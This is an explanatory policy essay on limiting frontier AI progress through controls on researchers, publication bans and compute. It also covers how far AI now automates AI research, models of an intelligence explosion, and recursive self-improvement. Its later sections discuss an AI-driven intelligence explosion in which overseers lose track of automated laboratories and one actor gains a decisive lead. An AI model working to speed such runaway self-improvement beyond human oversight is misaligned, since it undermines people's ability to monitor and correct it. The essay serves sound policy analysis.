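Getting more from less data or fewer chips takes ideas. People still come up with many of those ideas, although AI systems are taking over part of the work. If only a few people can do this research, a government might slow AI progress by restricting where they work, what they publish or what they study.

### A small and expensive workforce

Rough estimates of how many people can advance the frontier range from thousands to tens of millions, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a MIRI paper. The low figure covers technical staff at the frontier companies, and the high one includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks hiring, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced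 engineering jobs at ten companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

Far fewer people have led a large training run. A recruiter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* puts the number in China at 200. Recruiters gain from making candidates seem scarce, but the list of core researchers ByteDance wanted to hire in 2024 also had only a few hundred names.

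Developers pay such people a great deal. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Ning (2026) recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder both said Meta was making offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. OpenAI's 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Wilkins relays in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. That comes to about $6 billion, two-thirds of what OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute that year, although many of those employees aren't researchers.

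Anthropic spends much less on people than on compute. It spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. In the first half of the year alone, it spent more than $7.3 billion on compute, partly to serve customers, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

High pay shows that a company badly wants particular researchers, but it is weaker evidence that a shortage of researchers limits the whole field. Ning argues that companies set pay according to what they would lose if a rival employed the person. One failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan, so someone who prevents it is worth almost any salary. On this account, pay is high partly because each researcher directs so much compute. Hiring a rival's best researcher can also be very valuable to a company while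 adding little to overall progress, because the rival loses what the company gains.

Growth rates provide a better argument that people are the scarce input. Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, Nolan reports, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If chips can't easily replace researchers, the slower-growing input will eventually hold back the other.

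In a CSET survey of more than 400 researchers, published in April 2023, respondents named talent more often than compute as their main constraint. More of them said talent was important to a project's success than said the same of compute, and more said talent limited which projects they took on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute.

But CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* is now mostly a record of what the wider field thought before ChatGPT came out. It took place in June and July 2022 and covered the whole field, in which many projects need few chips. The heaviest users of compute worried about it more than the others did. Musser (2023), the survey's lead author, wanted policy to respond to the whole field and "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". But a government trying to slow frontier developers would be targeting those models.

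### What moves with a researcher

Researchers change employers often. Of the people Meta hired between 2021 and early 2023, 64% were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI, 78% at Google DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Ning cites a later count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Many of those who leave go straight to a competitor. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hired 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, according to Zeki.

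One widely repeated figure exaggerates this movement. Ning reports that the median researcher at Anthropic has been there for only 0.8 years. But Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four-fifths of its current employees must have arrived within those 21 months, so the median stay would be short even if nobody had left.

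Researchers who change employers take with them what the old employer learned from its experiments. Suppose a company tries 100 ideas on small models. Ten look promising, but only two of those still help in a large model, and finding them takes ten large tests. A researcher who has seen the results can immediately tell a new employer which two work, which saves it the compute for the other eight tests. Wallstreetcn describes companies as buying "recipes" of this kind, which include the model size, data mix and order of training. Some candidates reportedly reveal parts of the recipe in job interviews.

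Know-how can therefore partly replace the compute used for experiments, at least for a company that is catching up. At the frontier, nobody has run the tests yet, so developers still need the compute to run them.

### Ideas and the experiments behind them

If researchers can develop better methods on a handful of chips, compute limits will leave much of their work unaffected. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute new methods need. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the calculations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

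The inventors of the transformer used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on one machine with eight chips of the time. A single H100 running at half its peak speed could do the same calculations in less than a day.

A quarter of the innovations used almost no training compute. They were mostly quicker ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check that the results were still right. Some still needed a lot of hardware for short tests. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, used negligible FLOP but required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

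Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. About half used no more hardware than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total calculations equal to the amount used to train GPT-2. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

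This is encouraging for researchers under restrictions. The American rule of November 2026 still lets a Chinese company rent over 90 times the computing power of Barnett's eight H100s abroad without a licence. A university or a small secret project could also obtain eight chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

However, the study probably understates how much compute innovations need. It counts only the experiments in the published papers, so it misses failed attempts and later work that showed an idea also helped in large models. It also leaves out post-training and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have needed less compute, because they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

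Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing network size and data. The transformer fits easily under Barnett's cap. Training the Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, several hundred times the GPT-2 limit, although researchers might have found the same rule with smaller runs.

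Practitioners cited by Scher say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Small tests also could not have shown the transformer's inventors its full value. For this reason, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) predicts that hardware controls will do less against methods that already help small models. A researcher under such controls can therefore produce many ideas but has trouble telling which ones will improve a frontier model.

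Barnett also found that the FLOP used to develop a new method rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used negligible compute. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need roughly 1,000 H100s, more than the 750 that the November rule allows. The cap could then slow new research considerably, even though it would have had little effect on past research.

### Controls on movement, hiring and publication

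The most familiar controls on researchers are border controls. A government can refuse visas to foreign researchers or stop its own from leaving. These measures affect which country benefits from researchers but don't reduce the number of researchers in the world.

*The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes how a small group of scientists worked out how to forecast the weather by computer after the Second World War, and how their moves helped determine which countries led the field. Students of the Japanese meteorologist Syono went to the United States, for example, while Rossby moved to Sweden. In 2024, the United States was still slightly ahead as a destination for top AI researchers. If it turned them away, its companies would lose staff and foreign competitors would gain candidates. Visa limits might therefore slow American developers, but they are a poor way to protect an American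 lead. They would not have stopped DeepSeek either, because it has relied on researchers from within China, many of whom had never studied or worked at a university abroad.

Hiring limits work at a smaller scale. Fortune (2025) reports that some developers already make staff sign noncompete agreements, which stop them from joining a rival for a time. A government could require a similar waiting period for everyone who leaves a frontier developer, or forbid its citizens to work for certain foreign companies. The American chip rules of October 2022 were similar to such a ban, requiring US citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China. A waiting period would mostly slow the companies that are catching up, and might even benefit the leader, since its staff would have fewer places to go.

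Publication review limits what researchers tell outsiders. Companies already review papers for commercial reasons. Nolan reports that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Zeki suspects that tighter publication rules made the company less attractive to researchers. A government could require review by law, either to keep dangerous methods from spreading or to keep them from a foreign competitor.

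Barnett's list suggests that published work matters, since 12 of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from outside DeepSeek. But secrecy may delay competitors for only a limited time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, working from limited public information. Several other laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first. Epoch AI suggests that competitors work harder at a problem once they know somebody has solved it. Publication review can't keep them from finding out if the company sells the finished product.

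*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secret methods could slow smaller developers considerably, but argues that these developers will eventually catch up if some progress remains public. A delay might be enough for a government that needs a year or two, but one that wants to keep a method secret permanently would also have to prevent other people from discovering it.

### Prohibiting specified research

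A government could go further and forbid certain research. Scher studies how officials might check compliance with such a ban under an international agreement that also restricts chips. He doesn't say which research countries should prohibit. He lists 28 mechanisms, divided into four groups by target, and admits that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

An agreement could include a whistleblower scheme that protects and rewards people who report secret research, and perhaps offers asylum to them and their families. The American financial regulator, the SEC, runs a comparable programme that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret project needs several capable people to keep quiet, so each recruit adds a risk of exposure.

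Scher suggests placing permanent auditors at companies that openly employ frontier researchers, to check that nobody is conducting forbidden research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditing research is probably harder, because an auditor has to understand what an experiment is for.

A third set of mechanisms applies to chips whose location the authorities already know. Software could examine a cluster's power use, memory traffic and users to check whether it is running forbidden experiments. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, but mining is narrow and repetitive, while an experiment may look much like permitted work. Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would address the problem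 of tiny secret laboratories, because a group that found a better method on eight chips would expose it by applying it at scale on a monitored cluster.

The last group of measures is meant to stop knowledge from spreading. Companies could keep their methods and best data secret, and the law could require them to. The American Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, since it classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default, even when a private person works it out. Scher points out that an algorithmic secret can be a very small piece of knowledge, which makes it hard to protect.

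Most people would probably obey a ban on frontier AI research. Investors would also withdraw, and the research might become stigmatized. Scher informally estimates that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

Even if the estimate is right, progress need not fall by the same proportion. Suppose that it describes the number of researchers at work and that their compute stays constant. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula for combining researchers and compute says that a tenth of the researchers would produce

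$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.18,$$

or 18% of the earlier output, and a hundredth of them would produce 2%. With an elasticity of 2, the results are 43% and 30%. A ban on research alone would therefore accomplish much less if chips can easily replace researchers. The people who carried on wouldn't be a random sample either. A government running a secret project could choose excellent researchers and protect them from prosecution.

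### Objections to a research ban

A ban on research makes it a crime to find something out, even if the researcher never builds a dangerous system. Supporters can reply that societies already accept some such limits. American institutions review experiments on people before they begin, and the law restricts nuclear secrets. The nuclear precedent is imperfect, because weapon designs have few civilian uses, whereas the same AI method may improve translation, medicine and cyberattacks. But it shows that a democracy can restrict dangerous knowledge without abolishing science.

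Surveillance is a more practical worry. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, offices where researchers may not bring their phones, polygraph tests and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He also notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, though he thinks even a weak signal might prompt further investigation. One response is to have software read a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. If the software worked, this would protect employees of known companies fairly well, but it would do little for people suspected of joining a covert project, since finding one requires intelligence work on individuals who may have done nothing wrong.

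It would also be hard to define what a ban covers. FlashAttention, one of the innovations in Barnett's list, performs a standard step of the transformer more efficiently without changing the result. It can make a hospital's model cheaper to run as well as a frontier developer's. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans so that they can find out whether a project is legal before starting it. But he concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to, and reviewers would face the same difficulty.

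The most serious objection seems to be vagueness. People can't obey a criminal law if they can't tell what it forbids, and cautious researchers would abandon lawful projects. A narrow rule against using new methods in training runs above a certain size would be clearer. It would leave small-scale research legal, including the work that produces new methods.

Researchers could also move to a country that hasn't banned the work. An agreement among many countries would leave them fewer places to go, and chip controls could keep those places from offering large clusters. These measures would work well against research that needs testing at scale, but poorly against early-stage research, which needs only a few chips and some office space.

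### Researchers on the four tests

It is easier to identify researchers than to find out what they are working on, which even a complete register of names wouldn't show. Zeki compiled its list from public information, and a government could ask the leading companies for names. People outside those companies are harder to identify. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examined 403 consultancies with about 3.3 million employees and estimated that around 1,100 of those employees were highly technical machine learning researchers. The 80% range was 252 to 3,165, wide enough to show how hard it is to identify such researchers from their résumés.

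Research knowledge has poor excludability because a government can keep a researcher out of a laboratory or a country, but it can't take back what the researcher knows. Punishing someone for taking a method to another company doesn't remove the method from that company.

Officials can count researchers objectively, but a headcount is a poor measure of research ability. Two researchers with the same job title may differ enormously in what they contribute, and there is no unit comparable to FLOP for measuring the difference. A legal limit on the number of researchers would encourage companies to keep the best ones and dismiss the rest.

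The AI workforce is fairly concentrated, but its concentration is less stable than that of the supply of advanced chips. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*) found that the 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers made 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Their broad definition of AI work includes jobs at banks and retailers. In the United States, about 27% of the firms at the centre of the AI hiring network dropped out of that group in an average year, compared with less than 10% in other kinds of work.

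Researchers can also leave and start a new company much faster than anyone can build a rival to ASML. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. A regulator who watched only established companies would soon have an outdated list.

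## When AI systems do the research

A list of researchers also becomes less useful when software does part of their work. A developer that wants more research labour can then use chips to run more copies of a model instead of recruiting people. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, one frontier developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

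The laboratory described earlier has 200 chips, and its ten researchers use 100 of them to run ten experiments a week. If a model could do a researcher's job and needed two chips to run, each experiment with an AI researcher would take 12 chips, ten for the experiment and two for the model. The 100 idle chips would then allow eight more experiments a week, for a total of 18.

Losing five people would cut the old laboratory's output from ten experiments to five, but the automated laboratory's output only from 18 to 17. Losing 50 chips would have made no difference to the old laboratory, but it would cut the automated one's output from 18 to 14. After automation, output is limited mainly by chips rather than people.

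AI researchers that ran on fewer chips wouldn't help this laboratory much, because the experiments already occupy most of the chips. Even if each researcher needed a single chip, the laboratory would complete only 19 experiments. Real researchers can often run smaller or fewer experiments, and much depends on how far they can reduce the size and number.

### How much of the research AI does

AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The company also says AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google report using AI in nearly all their technical work. Chan and colleagues, who collected these figures, add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

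These percentages don't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI took over 26% of the tasks and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the same staff could finish about 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. The true gain could be larger because people also get help with the tasks they keep, or smaller if nobody would have paid a person to do some of the automated work.

The amount of code is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

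The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data on models, compute and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

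Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. This last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the company's recent climb look too steep.

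METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the present acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI assistance alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Better methods found by developers could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The arrival of these models can't fully explain the acceleration at Anthropic, because METR's comparison period already included their first year. But METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025.

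METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute can still contribute as much as before if it keeps growing at its old rate, so the finding doesn't show that chips no longer matter. It suggests that AI assistance speeds up research at a company whose chip supply is growing, but it doesn't show what AI systems doing research could achieve with a fixed supply.

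Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but without the evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. An earlier disclosure shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

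### Evidence of smaller gains

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers elsewhere, whose median answers put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times.

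Controlled experiments have found less benefit from AI. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. METR (2026) reports that some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI in a later study, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took only 4% less time, and their confidence interval also included zero.

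These figures probably understate what AI can do now, because the later study tested tools from late 2025 and may have left out the developers and tasks that benefit most. Maintaining open-source software also differs from AI research. The experiments are more useful as a warning against relying on self-reports than as a measure of research at Anthropic today.

### From more labour to more research

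Suppose that Anthropic's employees are right about the twelvefold gain. The company still wouldn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because its researchers also need chips for their experiments. The formula for combining two inputs shows how much this matters. With adjustable weights, it is

$$R = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $R$ is research output, $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is research labour (people and AI systems together) and $a$ is the weight on compute. As before, $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution.

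If $a$ is 0.5, $K$ stays at 1 and automation raises $L$ from 1 to 100, output roughly doubles when $\sigma$ is 0.5, rises tenfold when $\sigma$ is 1 (where the formula becomes $K^{0.5}L^{0.5}$), and rises about 30-fold when $\sigma$ is 2. A hundredfold increase in human researchers would have the same effect. The table also shows what happens if a government then halves the compute available for experiments while labour stays the same.

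| $\sigma$ | Output after labour rises 100-fold | Loss from halving experiment compute, before automation | The same loss after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | About 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | About 30 | 27% | 5% |

Before automation, the effect of the restriction depends fairly little on $\sigma$, unless the inputs can hardly replace each other. After automation, it depends heavily on $\sigma$. A limit on experiments would halve research output if $\sigma$ is 0.5 but barely reduce it if $\sigma$ is 2.

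With 12 times the labour and $\sigma$ at 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.85, which is close to METR's estimate for the company. But $\sigma$ could also be 1 if employees exaggerate and labour has really risen only fourfold, because output would then double. Estimating $\sigma$ requires data on how developers respond when the relative price of chips and researchers changes.

### Two opposite estimates

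Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected such data for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The more easily compute replaces people, the further the company will go. In their baseline model,

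$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p},$$

where $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of a calculation.

The price of compute fell a great deal relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their research costs. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee.

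But a calculation may be the wrong thing to count. If researchers need to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, each experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore built a second model, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run,

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}.$$

Here $T$ is training compute, and $x$ reflects how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small-scale tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, $x$ is 1,000.

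Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on experiments, which suggests that they could not substitute researchers for experiments. The second model's estimate of $\sigma$ was $-0.10$, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

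Both estimates rely on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different ratio would give the same result, as long as it was constant. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio makes the number of frontier experiments constant.

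The baseline estimate of $\sigma$ is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a $\sigma$ below 1 means that a fixed supply of compute eventually limits what extra labour can achieve.

Better statistics alone won't settle which model is right, because the models differ over whether researchers need large experiments. Evidence that some methods show their full value only at scale favours the second model. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small tests and might learn to do this better. If AI researchers kept raising $x$, the same chips would yield ever more useful experiments, and the bottleneck would ease even if $\sigma$ were low.

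### Returns to research effort

In the most dramatic scenario, AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less, which Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. They worry that society would have too little time to adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but people would still have to make and administer the vaccines, while viruses spread by themselves. People could also lose track of what automated laboratories are doing, and a state or company with a modest lead could turn it into a decisive one.

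They focus on an explosion driven by software, because a developer can put a better model to work almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If they double their own efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But the easiest improvements come first, so each further improvement takes more effort.

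The returns to research effort, written $r$, determine which of these effects is stronger. If the total research done so far doubles, efficiency doubles $r$ times. With $r$ at 1.2, efficiency rises by a factor of $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3, so the AI workforce more than doubles and the next doubling of research takes less time. With $r$ at 0.8, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.7, and progress gradually slows.

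Chan and colleagues cite central estimates for $r$ of 1.2 to 1.9, which Anson Ho and Whitfill obtained from the history of three subfields of AI research. If $r$ stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The estimates depend heavily on what counts as research effort. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, and researchers are the only input, $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 2$, or about 1.6. But if the researchers also get more chips for experiments, and people and chips together make research effort grow fourfold each year, $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 4$, or about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. Some of the measured efficiency gain may also have come from using methods at growing scale, and that part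 would stop if compute stopped growing.

Even an accurate $r$ above 1 isn't enough if compute limits research. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality $A$ as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda},$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate of improvement, $\theta$ is a constant and $F$ is the research effort that compute and labour produce together. The exponent $\phi$ captures how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and $\lambda$ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. In these terms, $r$ is $\lambda/(1-\phi)$.

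Suppose that $\phi$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, which makes $r$ 1.2. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion requires only that $\phi + \lambda$ exceed 1, and here the sum is 1.1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, and an explosion requires $\phi$ alone to exceed 1, which is twice its value here. Whitfill and Wu consider such a high $\phi$ implausible because it would have allowed an explosion with a constant number of human researchers and no AI.

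Full automation may be a poor starting assumption, since some tasks could remain beyond AI for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. Even if AI can do many tasks, running inefficiently would slow research because a fixed stock of chips has to be split among them. If AI is efficient but can do only a few tasks, research still has to wait for people to do the rest. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both the share of tasks and the work per chip to increase fast enough.

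In his simulations, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. The share of tasks usually grew fast enough, but the central estimate for efficiency was 1.07, barely above the required 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the fastest fifth produced one. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Including these bottlenecks would probably lower the 49%, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

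Time could also limit progress. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make it finish sooner. Developers can instead train an existing model further, but nobody knows how much that would improve it.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how strongly one improvement leads to the next. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs such as people and training compute. Better methods change how hard it is to find further methods, and they also produce more capable AI systems, which help with the search.

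Suppose a 1% improvement in methods speeds up later improvements by 0.3% directly and by another 0.5% through better AI systems, for a total of 0.8%. Methods then improve faster in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate falls because the pace of improvement rises more slowly than the level already reached. The acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds 1%.

Cunningham and his co-authors compared this condition with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic based the index in METR's study. They calculated that the condition would hold only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested a gain of about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to a factor of 2.4, and a 15% gain to a factor of four.

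By this estimate, the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it had been getting stronger. The calculation is rough, and the true figure is below 9% if engineers overstate how much AI helps them. The estimate also dates from September 2026, before METR published its findings on Anthropic. thezvi takes those findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in its assessment. A doubling at a company that keeps adding compute also doesn't meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

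### What the answer means for limits on compute

If $\sigma$ is well below 1, compute for experiments is the input to restrict. A developer could run a million AI researchers and still make only modest progress, because the researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas. To limit progress this way, a rule would have to cover experiments, and the European compute threshold leaves most of them out.

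If $\sigma$ is 1, halving experiment compute cuts research output by 29%, however many AI researchers the developer has. The restriction is still useful, but the developer can offset it by roughly doubling its research labour.

If $\sigma$ is well above 1, limiting experiments alone achieves little. The government would also have to limit the AI systems doing the research, by restricting either the total number of chips or which models may do research, for instance with a waiting period for new models. Once AI can do nearly all of the work of human researchers, limiting the number of human researchers would do little at any of these values of $\sigma$.

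A limit on all chips, unlike a limit on experiments alone, also reduces the number of AI researchers. If AI systems do nearly all the research, halving the chips halves both inputs, so the formula gives half the output whatever $\sigma$ is. If better methods later let each chip run twice as many AI researchers, output recovers to 95% of its original level with $\sigma$ at 2, but stays at about half with $\sigma$ at 0.5. The same restriction could therefore cause a brief delay or a lasting slowdown, depending on $\sigma$.

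Developers have much of the data that would help distinguish these cases. Cunningham and his co-authors want them to publish how fast their methods improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. It would be especially useful to know how large their experiments are compared with their biggest training runs, and how often results from small tests hold up in large ones.

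Historical records may not be enough to separate the effects of chips, people and AI assistance, because companies added all three at the same time. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials. A developer could, for example, give some teams half their usual compute for several months and compare their results with those of other teams. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures to officials and outside auditors. Keeping these reports confidential would partly answer McCandlish's objection that publication could help other developers go faster.

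## Physical capability

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, but most other work includes physical tasks that a person or machine must do, such as mixing chemicals, building a power station or flying a drone. Physical capability therefore matters to AI in three ways. Physical experiments give an AI system results to learn from. Factories make chips and construction crews build power stations, both of which further progress requires. And a finished system needs some means of acting to change anything outside a computer.

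Physical capability is slower to expand than software is to copy, because cells take time to grow in a laboratory, a chip factory takes years to build, and every robot needs its own motors and joints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

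### Learning from experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way of making a fluorescent protein. Over six months they ran more than 36,000 experiments and got the cost down to $422 a gram, compared with the $698 another team had reported. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the robots carried them out. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, but they switched to better DNA and cell extract at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5.

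In each of the six rounds of experiments, robots tested about 6,000 mixtures, but GPT-5 could use the results only about once a month. Adding robots would increase the number of mixtures tested per round but would not necessarily shorten the rounds.

Models also differ in how well they use experimental results. An early study found that language models choosing which genes to test next mostly ignored the results of previous rounds. A later study found that capable models do benefit from seeing those results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) confirmed this by comparing models that could see them with models that could see only which genes had been tested.

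AI agents are worse at choosing experiments than at interpreting them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked agents to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria, taking about five minutes per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, taking about 35 minutes. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The grading rewards agreement with what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a better idea could lose marks. The scores are also imprecise because there were only 20 tasks.

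Industry has so far seen little benefit from AI in the wet lab. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, 1% saw AI delivering value there, compared with 54% in regulatory paperwork, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*.

### How fast factories can make robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production has been doubling.

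| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
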